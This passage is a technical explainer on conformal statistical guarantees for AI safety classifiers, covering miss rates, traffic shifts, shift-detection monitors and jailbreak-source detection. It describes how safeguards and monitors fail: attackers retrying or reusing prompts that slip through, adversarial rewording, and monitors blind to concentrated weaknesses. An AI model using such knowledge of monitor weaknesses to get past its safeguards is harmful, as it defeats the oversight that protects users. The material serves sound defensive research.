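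The two numbers agree because the calculations are nearly the same. Vovk remarks that this kind of guarantee closely resembles the ordinary one obtained by fixing a classifier and counting its errors on held-out data. Conformal calibration adds the ability to choose the threshold from the same data that support the guarantee.

### When 5% overall means 23% for some prompts

Even a very large calibration set doesn't make the miss rate the same for every kind of prompt. If the safeguard misses 3% of nine-tenths of harmful prompts and 23% of the remaining tenth, the overall rate is

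0.9 × 3% + 0.1 × 23% = 5%.

The conformal guarantee holds exactly, even though one-tenth of the prompts account for nearly half of the misses. In the terms used for bank forecasts, split conformal prediction provides unconditional but not conditional coverage.

Vovk illustrated this with a spam filter. He calibrated it on 999 messages to make errors 5% of the time and tested it on 1,000 others, repeating the experiment with eight random splits. The average error rate was 5.75%, but it was 3.64% for legitimate email and 9.06% for spam. When he calibrated the two kinds of message separately, the rates became 5.10% and 5.15%. The error rate was also higher for messages with few dollar signs (6.70%) than for those with many (2.86%).

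A safeguard has to be calibrated on harmful prompts alone. Harmful prompts are so rare that a safeguard could miss every one and still meet a guarantee of at most 5% errors on all traffic.

### Why no method can promise the same limit for every prompt

Ideally, a developer could promise that the safeguard's chance of missing any individual prompt is at most p. Vovk proved that no useful method can guarantee this without assumptions about where the prompts come from, as did Lei and Wasserman in related work.

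The proof takes any prompt outside the calibration set, however harmless it looks, and compares the real world with a second one that is identical except that, once in a billion times, this exact prompt arrives as a harmful attempt. The calibration data would almost certainly be the same in both worlds, so the method would produce the same safeguard in both. But the guarantee has to hold in both. In the second world, the safeguard must block the prompt with a probability of at least 1 − p, so it must do the same in the real one. The same argument applies to every other prompt outside the calibration set. With p = 2%, the safeguard would have to block about 98% of all prompts, and blocking at random would work just as well.

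Strictly, the theorem concerns features that vary continuously, such as a model's internal state, and text is discrete. A prompt that recurs often enough can have its own calibration data. But most long prompts never recur, so the practical difficulty is the same.

The usual workaround is to assume that similar prompts have similar miss probabilities, so that a developer can learn about a new prompt from others like it. This assumption is plausible for many kinds of data but doubtful for prompts, because innocuous rewording greatly changed the probability of a harmful answer in the experiments on rare outputs.

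A more modest guarantee would cover every sufficiently large group. In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) describe a doctor whose forecasts are right for 95% of patients but could be wrong for every patient under 25. They consider a guarantee that holds for every possible group making up at least a share δ of the population. A crude way to get this is to guarantee a much lower overall error rate. If a safeguard misses at most 0.5% of all harmful prompts, no group that makes up at least a tenth of them can have a miss rate above 5%, because the misses in that group alone would then exceed 0.5% of all harmful prompts.

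Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do essentially better than this. Their theorem is about the width of prediction intervals for numbers, such as a change in blood pressure. The limit holds because the guarantee has to cover every group of the required size, including groups nobody would think to define. The way to do better is therefore to specify which groups matter.

### Guarantees for groups chosen in advance

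If the developer names a limited number of groups beforehand, it can calibrate a separate threshold for each. For a group g with n_g harmful prompts, k is p(n_g + 1) rounded down. The bound then holds within every group. In the example above, a 5% target would loosen the threshold for the nine-tenths of prompts with a 3% miss rate and tighten it for the rest.

A separate guarantee for each group requires much more data. Twenty languages and five subjects make 100 groups, and promising a miss rate of at most 2% takes at least 49 harmful prompts in each, or 4,900 in total. Even then, with k = 1, each group's true miss rate has a 14% chance of being more than double the promised rate, so about 14 of the 100 groups would probably miss more than 4% of attempts. Vovk suggests avoiding groups with fewer than about 100 examples. If a group has no calibration prompts, the only safe threshold is one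 that blocks everything in it.

Separate calibration also requires that each prompt belong to exactly one group. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees*, removed this restriction. Their method fits a threshold that depends on chosen features of the prompt, and it repeats the fit for each new prompt. Groups may overlap, so a prompt can count both as Swahili and as a question about chemistry without needing a separate group for Swahili chemistry questions. If the features are f_1 to f_m, the version with randomisation makes

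average of f_j × (I − p) = 0

for each of them, where I is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise. The dynamic quantile test checks the same condition, so the method builds in, on average over calibration sets, what the test looks for afterwards.

The condition also protects against some changes in traffic. If attackers double their use of Swahili, the new mix is a reweighted version of the old one, and the miss rate stays at p as long as the features can express the new weights. But the developer has to choose the features before knowing what will change. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) names this as a limitation and adds that the method produces larger prediction sets, which for a safeguard would mean blocking more harmless requests. With a very flexible set of features, the method covers almost any reweighting, but it estimates the rate it will reach rather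 than guaranteeing the target rate.

Nobody can list every feature that might matter, so a developer should still search the log for others. Braun and colleagues designed the held-out classifier test, described earlier, for that purpose.

### Misses that earlier misses cannot predict

Conformal prediction does better with one part of the information set, the record of past misses. Suppose the developer doesn't fix the threshold but updates it as harmful prompts arrive. For the t-th harmful prompt, it computes the rank

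u_t = (number of the first t harmful prompts that score no higher than the new one)/t,

where the count includes the new prompt itself. The safeguard lets the prompt through if u_t ≤ p. In other words, it compares each prompt with all the harmful ones so far and misses it only if it looks less harmful than nearly all of them.

Vovk proved in 2002 that if the prompts are exchangeable and no scores are equal, the ranks are independent of one another, and so are the misses. This holds even though each prompt joins the comparison set for all later ones.

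Learning that the tenth prompt had the third-lowest score of the first ten leaves all arrival orders of the first nine equally likely. The first nine ranks depend only on that order, so they and the tenth rank can't help to predict each other. The same reasoning applies at every step.

With p = 2%, the safeguard can't miss any of the first 49 harmful prompts, because u_t is never less than 1/t. Vovk's "smoothed" version removes this limit and handles tied scores by drawing a random number between 0 and 1 and counting only that fraction of the new prompt and of any others tied with it. The chance of a miss is then exactly p at every attempt, independently of all earlier ones. The resulting hit sequence satisfies the null hypothesis of the Kupiec and Christoffersen tests, so if such a safeguard fails those tests more often than chance allows, the prompts were not exchangeable.

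A threshold calibrated only once doesn't have this property. Angelopoulos and colleagues note that the ranks become dependent when every new case is compared with the same calibration set. A miss is then slight evidence that the threshold is too high. With 99 calibration prompts and k = 5, the chance of a miss is 5% at first and 6/101, or 5.9%, after one miss, by the formula for repeated success given earlier. With 1,999 prompts and k = 100, it rises only to 5.05%. An order test on one log won't detect this dependence because the true miss rate is the same throughout the log, so the dependence affects only the number of misses.

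Misses are independent only of earlier misses, so other information, such as a prompt's language, can still predict them if the safeguard is weak against prompts in one language. This is compatible with exchangeability, which requires only that such prompts arrive in no particular order. Runs of misses caused by people reusing a method that gets past the safeguard would violate exchangeability, so the theorem does not rule them out.

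The online procedure also requires the true label of every prompt, including those that got through. If nobody discovers the misses, the comparison set loses its lowest scores, and the threshold gradually rises, as it did when the developer recalibrated on blocked prompts.

### Testing exchangeability as prompts arrive

Since exchangeable prompts produce independent ranks spread evenly between 0 and 1, a doubter can bet against exchangeability in the same way as against a promised miss rate. Here the doubter multiplies the capital after each harmful prompt by a factor that is large when u_t is small. Angelopoulos and colleagues give the example

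M_t = M_(t−1) × (1 − λu_t)/(1 − λ/2),

where λ is a number between 0 and 1 fixed beforehand. If the prompts are exchangeable, the expected factor is at most 1, so Ville's inequality again limits the chance of ever reaching 20 to 5%. A capital process of this kind is called a conformal martingale.

With λ = 0.9, a prompt with a rank of 0.05 multiplies the capital by 1.74. Six such prompts in a row would raise it from 1 to 27, enough to reject exchangeability. All six might still have been above a threshold set to miss 2%. The test can therefore warn of a change before the safeguard has missed anything, whereas the betting test on the hit sequence can detect a change only after misses occur. It also needs little data, because it uses every harmful prompt, not only the few that get through.

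The warning fades as the new low-scoring prompts join the comparison set, because they stop looking unusual and their ranks rise. If the doubter's capital hasn't reached 20 by then, it may fall again. The formula also detects only downward drift in scores, which is the dangerous direction for a safeguard. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe it as a simple illustration that other martingales improve on.

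*Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (Qian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) uses conformal ranks to answer the narrower question of whether a stream of attacks comes from a method the defender already knows. The detector compares the target model's internal state on each prompt with calibration examples from every known method. For each method, it averages −ln u over the last ten prompts, where u is the prompt's conformal rank. This average is about 1 if the prompts come from that method and higher if they don't. The detector raises an alarm when the lowest of these averages is too high three times in a row. A switch between two known methods should therefore not cause an alarm once the last ten prompts all come from the second.

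This detector found 45.8% of unseen methods. Another, which accumulated evidence over the whole stream, found 64.8%, but evidence from before a switch affects its results for longer. With either detector added to two existing defences, the combination escalated 7 to 10 percentage points more of the attacks that had originally succeeded. Qian and colleagues reuse fixed calibration sets, so Vovk's independence theorem doesn't apply, and they prove a separate bound on false alarms. That bound assumes that prompts come from one method at a time, so on a system with many attackers, the developer would first have to separate their streams, perhaps by account.

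### Certifying a model's answers

The guarantees above concern whether a classifier blocks a prompt. *C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) applies similar statistics to the answers that a language model writes. A second model, called a guard, checks each claim in the answer as the language model writes it. If the guard classifies a claim as unsafe, the system deletes it and the language model writes a replacement. After too many failed attempts, the system alters the language model's stored intermediate results so that it writes something different.

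The risk of an answer is the guard's estimate of the probability that the answer is unsafe. The developer runs the system on N calibration prompts, averages the risks, and computes an upper limit on the expected risk that should hold with probability at least 1 − δ. The limit is the smaller of two bounds, Hoeffding's and Bentkus's. For example, if the average risk on 1,000 answers is 5% and δ is 5%, the limit is about 6.6%. If the average is zero, the limit is 0.3%.

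Kang and colleagues write their theorem as if it limited the risk of each answer, but the inequalities in their proof bound averages. The certificate therefore has the same weakness as a conformal miss rate, since a low average can include some answers that are certainly unsafe.

A developer can also start from a risk limit and search for settings that meet it. Testing many settings would make it likely that one passes by luck, so the method divides δ among them. Kang and colleagues tried this with a limit of 10% on two Llama models, using two standard collections of harmful requests. They added text to the requests that was optimised to get past the models' refusals. The measured risk stayed below 10% in every setting they certified, and stricter settings gave lower and steadier risks. The system took about seven seconds per answer, or under five when it stored the guard's intermediate results.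 Generating ten answers and keeping the safest took more than 40 seconds.

The limit applies to harm as the guard rates it, though attaching any such limit to free text is a real achievement. A harmful answer that the guard rates as safe adds almost nothing to the measured risk, and the system searches for answers that the guard accepts. If refusal phrases caused the guard to make errors, as they did with some of the classifiers that Feng, Zang and colleagues tested, the certificate would remain mathematically valid while harmful answers got through. Having people grade a random sample of the calibration answers would show how much the guard's ratings differ from theirs, and a limit based on their grades would be more useful than one based on the guard's.

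Kang and colleagues acknowledge that they depend on the guard and that new kinds of request or attack could invalidate the limit. Their test attacks were optimised against the underlying language models rather than the complete system with its guard.

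## Keeping the guarantee when traffic changes

The conformal bound assumes that new harmful prompts are exchangeable with the ones the developer used for calibration. This assumption seldom holds for long, because attackers' habits change over months, as the 2023 data showed. Statisticians have developed several ways to correct for this, which differ mainly in what the developer has to know about the new traffic.

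### How a change breaks the bound

The proof uses exchangeability in one step, to show that a new harmful prompt is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking of scores. If attackers adopt a wording that the classifier scores lower, new prompts fall among the k lowest scores more often, and the chance of a miss can exceed k/(n + 1).

The bound can fail even if no prompt becomes harder to catch. In the last section's example, the safeguard kept its promised 5% only because the weaker group, with its 23% miss rate, made up a tenth of attempts. If that share grows to three-tenths, the rate becomes

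0.7 × 3% + 0.3 × 23% = 9%.

For any fixed threshold, the miss rate can rise by at most the total variation distance between the old and new score distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same set of scores. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, prove a related bound and point out that it depends on the scores and only indirectly on the prompts. If attackers switch from chemistry to biology but the classifier scores the new requests like the old ones, the guarantee still holds. However, the developer can't measure this distance without knowing which of the new prompts are harmful, including those the classifier missed.

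### Weighting the calibration prompts

A developer who knows how the mix has changed can give more weight to the calibration prompts that have become more common. Weighted conformal prediction, which Tibshirani and colleagues proposed in 2019, uses the ratio

r(x) = (frequency of prompt x among new harmful prompts) / (its frequency among old ones).

The developer then picks the highest threshold for which

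(total r of calibration prompts below the threshold + r of the new prompt) / (total r of all calibration prompts + r of the new prompt) ≤ p.

If every ratio is 1 and k − 1 calibration prompts score below the threshold, this is the ordinary rule, k/(n + 1) ≤ p.

Suppose the developer calibrated on 1,000 harmful prompts, of which 100 came from the weaker group. When that group's share of attempts rises from 10% to 30%, each of its prompts gets a weight of 3, and each of the other 900 gets 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78. The old threshold missed 27 of the 900 and 23 of the 100. With the weights, those 50 misses count as 27 × 0.78 + 23 × 3, or about 90 out of 1,000, which is the new miss rate of 9%. The developer lowers the threshold until the weighted total of misses is just under 50.

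If the ratios are exact, the bound holds again as long as any given prompt is still as likely to get through as before. The weights therefore can't correct for an update to the model. They also don't help with a kind of attack that never appeared in the old traffic. The ratio for those prompts is infinite and no threshold satisfies the rule, so the safeguard has to block all of them.

In practice the developer has to estimate the ratios, usually by training a classifier to distinguish old prompts from new ones. If the classifier is trained on equal numbers of both and gives a prompt a 75% chance of being new, the estimated ratio is 0.75/0.25 = 3. This normally requires only a batch of unlabeled new prompts. Estimating the ratios for a safeguard is harder, because they have to compare new harmful prompts with old harmful prompts, and nearly all new traffic is harmless. A classifier trained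 on raw traffic would mostly learn how the harmless prompts have changed.

The ratios are hard to estimate for text because most long prompts never recur, which leaves no frequencies to compare. Lin and colleagues therefore convert each prompt into 384 numbers that represent its meaning and estimate the ratios from those. They also replace the new prompt's own ratio with the largest one in the calibration set, so that a single unfamiliar prompt can't make the method useless. This weakens the guarantee, which can fall short by an amount that depends on how far the scores have shifted.

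Lin and colleagues tested the weighted method on multiple-choice exam questions. A conformal method returns a set of possible answers to each question, and its coverage is the share of sets that contain the right one. The target was 90%. They calibrated on one subject and tested on another, for all 272 ordered pairs of 17 subjects and 16 open language models. With every model, the ordinary method's coverage fell well below 90% on some pairs, and with several models it fell short on more than half. Weighting raised the median coverage for every model and made the sets only modestly larger.

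Weighting worked less well on safety classifiers. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) tested it on two small classifiers, DeBERTa and Text-Moderation, and two about a hundred times larger, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma. The method returned "harmful", "harmless" or both for each prompt, again with a coverage target of 90%. The table shows coverage before and after the traffic switched to disguised harmful requests from public collections.

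| Classifier | Before the switch | After, no weights | After, weighted | After, weights from 32 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 91% | 82.5% | 98.5% | no measured loss |
| Text-Moderation | 88% | 79% | 81% | not reported |
| Llama Guard 3 | 89% | 54% | 56% | 88.5% |
| ShieldGemma | 91.5% | 69% | 76.5% | 89.5% |

Weighting had almost no effect for three of the four classifiers because the estimated ratios gave every old prompt the same weight. Each calibration set had 300 prompts, and each classifier's internal state has between 768 and 4,096 numbers per prompt. With so many numbers and so few prompts, a simple classifier can separate the old prompts perfectly from the new ones. It then gives every old prompt almost no chance of being new, so every weight falls to the lowest value the software allows.

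The developer gets no warning when this happens. A common check on weights is the effective sample size, the square of their sum divided by the sum of their squares. For the 1,000 prompts in the example above, it is about 690, because unequal weights make the data less informative. For the collapsed weights, it is 300 out of 300, the highest possible value, so the check doesn't reveal the problem.

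Compressing the internal state to 32 numbers before estimating the ratios restored coverage to almost 90% for Llama Guard and ShieldGemma. ShieldGemma's weights collapsed again with 64 numbers, and both models' weights collapsed with 128. Leong measured this recovery only on the public collections. Paraphrased harmful prompts had lowered Llama Guard's coverage more, to about 18%, and nobody has shown that compression would restore it.

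Even the good results are measurements with no guarantee, because all the calibration prompts were harmless and all the new ones were labelled harmful. Reweighting the calibration prompts cannot make them represent the new ones.

### Recognising the groups

The problem is easier if the new traffic is only a different mixture of groups that the developer already knows. Wang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts*, train a second classifier to estimate the probability λ_k that a new case belongs to group k. In a safeguard's terms, if b_k of the n_k calibration prompts in group k score below the threshold, the developer picks the highest threshold for which

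λ_1(b_1 + 1)/(n_1 + 1) + … + λ_K(b_K + 1)/(n_K + 1) ≤ p.

The rule sets a threshold for each prompt separately, so the developer doesn't have to know the new mixture of groups. When a prompt certainly belongs to one group, its threshold is the same as if the developer had calibrated on that group alone. When the group is uncertain, the threshold is a compromise between groups.

The guarantee holds if the second classifier's estimated probabilities of group membership are exactly right, which is unrealistic. It also holds under a weaker condition called multicalibration. In every mixture of prompts the system might receive, 30% of the prompts that the classifier gives a 30% chance of being in a group must belong to it, and likewise for every other percentage. An even weaker condition, multiaccuracy, requires only that the average estimate in each mixture match the group's true share. With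 multiaccuracy alone, the developer has to average the estimates over a batch of new prompts and use one threshold for the whole batch. For a safeguard, the batch would have to consist of harmful prompts, so the developer would again need to know which prompts are harmful.

Wang and colleagues tested these methods on photographs from 26 groups, in 100 random mixtures, with a target coverage of 95%. The ordinary method missed the target in some mixtures, while the methods with a group classifier reached it in all of them. A single threshold strict enough for the hardest group also reached the target in every mixture, without having to recognise any groups. But it was far more cautious than necessary, and in a safeguard it would block many more harmless users.

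Another version of the method doesn't need group labels. It uses only the calibration cases most similar to the new one (a tenth of all calibration cases in the test on photographs) and gives the closest ones the most weight. This reached the target in most mixtures, though there is no proof that it will. Another test used the method to flag a language model's false answers. It was calibrated only on false answers, much as a safeguard is calibrated on harmful prompts. As the mix of trivia and mathematics questions changed, the share of false answers it caught stayed closer to the target than with the ordinary method.

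Harmful prompts may not be as easy to tell apart as trivia and mathematics, because a request disguised as fiction could be most similar to other fiction, whatever it asks for. Also, no mixture of the groups in the calibration data can include a group that is missing from that data.

### Correcting the threshold after every outcome

Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, requires no knowledge of how the traffic has changed. Instead, the developer has to learn the outcome of every case. The safeguard keeps a working level a_t, which is the miss rate it currently uses to set its threshold. After each harmful attempt, it updates the level by

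a_(t+1) = a_t + γ(p − I_t),

where I_t is 1 for a miss and 0 for a stopped attempt, and γ is the step size. With a promised rate of 5% and a step size of 0.01, a miss lowers the level by 0.0095 and a stopped attempt raises it by 0.0005. At a level of zero or below the safeguard blocks everything, and at 1 or above it lets everything through.

Adding up the updates over T attempts gives

(observed miss rate) − p = (a_1 − a_(T+1)) / (γT).

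The level can't wander far. Once it reaches zero there are no more misses to lower it, and once it reaches 1 every attempt is a miss and lowers it. It therefore always stays between −γ and 1 + γ, so

|observed miss rate − p| ≤ [max(a_1, 1 − a_1) + γ] / (γT).

With a starting level of 0.05, the right-hand side is 0.96/(0.01 × T), so the observed rate is within 9.6 percentage points of the promised rate after 1,000 attempts and within 0.96 points after 10,000.

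The 9.6-point margin is larger than the promised 5% miss rate, but nearly all of it allows for missing too few attempts. The safeguard can miss too many only if the level falls, and the level starts 0.05 above zero. After 1,000 attempts, the miss rate can therefore exceed 5% by at most (0.05 + 0.01)/(0.01 × 1,000), or 0.6 points. After 10,000, the limit is 0.06 points.

This guarantee holds for any sequence of attempts and any classifier, even a bad one, because the safeguard can always lower its average miss rate by blocking all traffic. For example, six misses in a row would lower the level from 0.05 to −0.007, and the safeguard would then block everything until at least 15 more harmful attempts had arrived. If one exchange in 1,000 is a harmful attempt, it would block about 15,000 exchanges, nearly all of them harmless.

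The bound also covers only the average miss rate, so the misses can be concentrated in one kind of attempt. Suppose half of all harmful attempts are in a language where the safeguard misses 10%, and it misses none of the rest. The average is exactly 5%. Attempts in the weak language lower the level by 0.0005 on average and the others raise it by 0.0005, so the changes cancel on average and the weakness remains. Anyone who can see the language of a prompt can still tell which attempts might succeed. Like split conformal prediction, the method gives unconditional but not conditional coverage. The developer could keep a separate level for each language, which would remove this pattern but not others that the developer hadn't thought to check.

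The rule also creates a pattern in the timing of misses where there was none. Each miss lowers the level, so if the traffic hasn't changed, the chance of a miss on the next attempt falls from 5% to about 4%, or to 0.25% with a step size of 0.05. The larger step responds faster to real changes and narrows the bound to 2 points after 1,000 attempts, but it makes the timing of misses easier to predict.

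The greatest difficulty in applying the rule to a safeguard is that it requires knowing outcomes, and many misses are never discovered. Suppose the developer discovers half of the misses and never learns that the other half were harmful attempts. The rule would then keep the miss rate in the developer's record at 5%, while the true rate settled at about 9.5%.

### Learning from one label in twenty

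*Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a system can learn from far fewer labels. In the paper's setting, the system either answers a case and never finds out whether it was right, or declines to answer and gets the true label. A cheap monitor that sometimes passes a prompt to a human reviewer works this way.

The method declines at random with probability T^(−1/3) in a run of T cases, which is 5% for a run of 8,000. Each label shows how every candidate threshold would have done on that case. The method keeps a running score for each threshold and chooses higher-scoring thresholds more often. A threshold scores higher for including the true label, and higher still if it is also tight. Labels count for more in the score if the method was less likely to request them.

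If the developer sets a target β and the method chooses among M thresholds, its expected coverage is at least

β − (2√(ln M) + 1) / T^(1/3).

Cases on which the method declines count as failures. The bound tightens slowly. With six thresholds, it allows a shortfall of about 20 points after 6,400 cases, and reducing that to one point takes about 50 million cases.

Actual coverage was much better than that in a test on safety prompts. Skalse and colleagues trained a small classifier to sort prompts into 14 classes, one for safe prompts and 13 for kinds of risk. They trained it only on plainly worded prompts, and its accuracy fell from 0.785 on such prompts to 0.591 on adversarially reworded prompts. They then ran the method on 6,404 reworded prompts with a target of 0.75.

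| Candidate thresholds | Coverage | Average size of the set, out of 14 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.776 | 5.75 |
| 64 | 0.721 | 2.99 |

More thresholds allowed a finer choice, which made the sets about half as large but reduced coverage somewhat. Beyond 64 thresholds, neither set size nor coverage changed much. Adaptive conformal inference produced smaller sets at similar coverage, but the gap was fairly small considering that it received the label after every prompt, while the other method received about one label in twenty.

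These figures don't translate into a miss rate. A set of three classes may include both "safe" and a kind of risk, which leaves the developer to decide whether to block the prompt, and confusing two kinds of risk isn't a miss. The experiment also didn't include a change partway through, because the researchers ran the plain and reworded prompts separately, each in random order. It shows that the method can find a usable threshold for unfamiliar prompts from few labels. The researchers did test a sudden change on images, and coverage recovered quickly. The proof covers any sequence fixed in advance, but not one that an attacker chooses in response to the safeguard's decisions.

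### Noticing that the traffic has changed

A developer that can't get labels may still be able to detect a change in the classifier's scores. Leong tested this with the same four classifiers. Each run had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 prompts of a new kind. A monitor compared the latest 100 or 200 scores with the first 100 or 200, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. It raised an alarm when the gap was larger than almost any in 50 streams without a change.

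Leong counted a detection if the monitor raised an alarm after the change and none on a matching stream without the change. This happened in 694 of 800 runs, or 86.8%. With the window of 100 scores, the alarm came an average of 39.7 prompts after the change. The monitor raised an alarm in every run, but the other 106 didn't count because it had also raised one before the change or on the unchanged stream.

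The delay depended on both the classifier and the kind of change. The table gives the average number of prompts before the alarm, over both window sizes.

| Classifier | Paraphrased harmful prompts | Prompts in Singlish | Public collections of disguised requests | Text optimised to mislead a classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 28 | 32 | 24 | 37 |
| Text-Moderation | 35 | 33 | 25 | 25 |
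| Llama Guard 3 | 70 | 94 | 42 | 28 |
| ShieldGemma | 86 | 83 | 28 | 28 |

A developer therefore can't assume that a monitor which works well with one classifier will be as quick with another.

However, Leong measured artificial changes in scores, not losses of accuracy. The prompts switched all at once from harmless to mostly harmful, so an alarm may show only that harmful prompts had arrived. Some of the material was also flawed. In one sample, about 20% of the paraphrases were refusals by the model that was supposed to write them. In a fifth kind of change, which used long prompts, the software cut off the harmful part of most prompts.

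In real traffic, new kinds of prompts usually make up a much smaller share. In a simulation based on DeBERTa's scores, new prompts had to make up at least a fifth of the traffic for the monitor to detect them 80% of the time. A method called CUSUM, which adds up small deviations over time, detected a share of 4%, but needed about 930 prompts to do so. An increase from one harmful attempt in 1,000 to two is far below either level. The monitor also cannot detect an attack that gives harmful prompts the same scores as harmless ones. On 22 prompts altered to mislead DeBERTa, the monitor that used DeBERTa's scores failed to detect them in 38 of 40 runs.

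Ordinary variety in harmless traffic caused the opposite problem. When Leong mixed in code, creative writing and longer chats, DeBERTa's false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Setting the alarm threshold on a sample of the mixed traffic lowered the rate to 2.6%. This repair is easy, but the developer has to repeat it whenever the harmless traffic changes.

Leong also tried a betting monitor similar to the conformal martingale described in the last section. It raised false alarms on at most 1% of unchanged streams, compared with 2% to 9.5% for the first monitor. The false-alarm test was easy, though, because the software drew those streams from the same 500 scores the monitor used as its reference. With the two large classifiers, the betting monitor missed diluted changes far more often than the first monitor did. When the share of new prompts rose gradually to a fifth of the traffic, it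 detected the change in 13% of runs with Llama Guard and 30% with ShieldGemma, compared with 97% and 100% for the first monitor.

*The Premise Is the Problem* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows in simulations that a betting monitor can raise false alarms in almost every run when its scores are not exchangeable. The paper studies forecasts of series such as weather and electricity use, where each forecast covers the next 96 time steps. A new forecast starts at every step, so two consecutive forecasts share 95 of their 96 outcome values, and their errors rise and fall together even when nothing has changed. In simulations without any change, the monitor should have raised a false alarm in no more than about 3 of 60 runs. It raised one in 2 or 3 runs when every forecast had fresh outcomes, and in 58 or 59 when the outcomes overlapped. Using only every 96th forecast restored the guarantee,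 provided that the monitor knew the true size of the random errors.

The study didn't include safety classifiers, but the same arithmetic applies to them. If a monitor tracks the average score of the last ten prompts, consecutive averages share nine prompts. If it rates each turn of a conversation together with all the earlier turns, the overlap is even larger. A developer can avoid this by using blocks of prompts that don't overlap, but alarms will be slower. Removing the overlap may not be enough, because real prompts also arrive in related bursts. On the real series, errors from forecasting models that never changed set off the monitor in all 45 runs.

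Han and colleagues also found that when a system keeps learning, its monitor can miss a change in the data. After a lasting change, a detector tracking the errors of an unchanging model raised an alarm in 28 of 45 runs, and in none of the matching runs without a change. The same detector never raised an alarm when tracking the errors of a system that had adapted. A developer who retrains a safeguard every week could therefore keep an old copy running alongside it, used only to detect changes in traffic.

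### Monitors that return no score

All these methods assume that the classifier returns a score. Leong found that a monitor can return no score without any error message. Leong asked three reasoning models from 2025 (OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro) to rate the risk of 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts. With a limit of 16 tokens (word fragments) per reply, each model used all 16 on hidden reasoning and returned an empty answer to all 100 prompts. With a limit of 500 tokens, each returned at least 99 valid scores, and those scores separated harmful from harmless prompts perfectly.

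A token limit that works for harmless prompts may be too low for harmful ones. In a more detailed test, o3 needed a limit of 46 tokens to return a valid score half the time on simple harmless prompts, and 117 on harmful prompts with added adversarial text. According to the fitted curves, o3 would return valid scores for about 92% of the harmless prompts and 6% of the harmful ones with a 60-token limit. The harmful prompts were also longer, so the harm itself may not explain the difference.

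The effect of an empty answer depends on how the surrounding software treats it. Leong's software recorded it as the highest risk, which would block every user. Software that recorded it as safe would let every harmful attempt through and log each one as harmless. Recalibration cannot correct this, so the developer should test the limit using harmful prompts before deployment and record an empty answer as a failure of the monitor.

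## Keeping the guarantee against attackers who adapt

An attacker can break the conformal guarantee without writing a new kind of prompt. Suppose there are 1,000 harmful prompts that people might send, and the safeguard misses 50 of them. If people choose among the 1,000 at random, the miss rate is 5%. If an attacker instead tries prompts at random until one gets through and then keeps sending that one, the first success takes 20 attempts on average, and about 81 of the first 100 attempts get through. The prompts, their scores and the threshold are the same in both cases. The bound fails because the attacker keeps sending a prompt from the bottom of the score ranking, so the attempts are no longer exchangeable with the calibration prompts.

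Even attackers who learn nothing from their failures gain by trying again. If each try has an independent 5% chance, 20 tries have a 1 − 0.95^20 = 64% chance of at least one success. The safeguard still misses only 5% of attempts, as promised, but nearly two-thirds of these attackers get what they want. (The share is lower if some goals are much easier than others.)

To limit an attacker with 20 tries to a 5% chance of success, the developer would have to guarantee a miss rate of 0.25% per attempt. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds is then at most 5%, even if the attempts depend on each other. Split conformal calibration at that rate takes at least 399 harmful prompts, compared with 19 for a rate of 5%, and the stricter threshold blocks more harmless prompts. The guarantee holds only if the attacker's prompts are exchangeable with the calibration prompts. An attacker who chooses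 each prompt after seeing the results of earlier ones can still succeed more than 5% of the time.

### Guarantees for small changes to an input

One way to restore a guarantee is to assume a limit on how far the attacker can alter an input. *Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction* (Gendler, Weng and colleagues, 2022) does this for image classifiers, where an attacker adds noise too faint for people to notice. The method needs a number M, the most that a permitted alteration can change the score. For a safeguard, the developer would calibrate on unaltered harmful prompts, find the usual threshold and lower it by M. An altered prompt then gets through only if the original scored below the usual threshold, and the chance of that is at most k/(n + 1), as before.

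The bound covers every permitted alteration at once. If the original request scores at or above the usual threshold, the safeguard blocks all its altered versions, however many the attacker tries. The developer also doesn't need to learn any outcomes after calibration.

The drawback is more false positives. Suppose the scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for harmless prompts and 4 for harmful ones, and the usual threshold misses 5% of unaltered harmful prompts.

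| M | Worst miss rate if the threshold stays | Harmless prompts blocked if it falls by M |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0.9% |
| 0.5 | 12.6% | 3.2% |
| 1 | 25.9% | 8.8% |
| 2 | 63.9% | 36.1% |

The middle column corresponds to a second use that Gendler and colleagues suggest, which is to leave the threshold unchanged and calculate how much damage an attack could do.

Nobody knows M for most neural networks, so the researchers built a score for which they could calculate it. They added random noise to many copies of the input, averaged the scores and converted the average to the scale of a bell curve. This smoothed score changes only slowly as the input changes, and its M is the size of the largest permitted alteration divided by the standard deviation of the noise. More noise lowers M but makes the classifier less accurate. Noise twice as large as the alteration worked well, giving an M of 0.5.

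In tests on three collections of images, the ordinary conformal method was supposed to include the right label 90% of the time, but under attack it did so 27%, 29% and 38% of the time. Smoothing alone raised the rate to between 87% and 88%. Adjusting the threshold as well raised it to slightly above 90%, but made the sets of labels larger. The method used up to 256 noisy copies of each image to approximate an average, whereas the theorem strictly applies only to the exact average.

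Later work has tried to shrink the prediction sets and reduce the computation. *Robust Conformal Consensus* (2026) still describes the resulting sets as often overly conservative. *Probabilistically robust conformal prediction* (2023) aims for smaller sets by covering most alterations rather than all, which suits accidental noise better than attackers who search for the worst case. In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) reduced the computation needed to certify that no small alteration has changed an image's label. The standard certificate took 2,000 runs of the classifier per image and certified 70% of images. Theirs took 51 runs, 50 of them to find the label, and certified 56%. In exchange, up to 5% of altered images may receive a certificate they shouldn't have. That limit is an average over random noise drawn anew for each input, so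 an attacker who can retry gets more chances at a wrong certificate.

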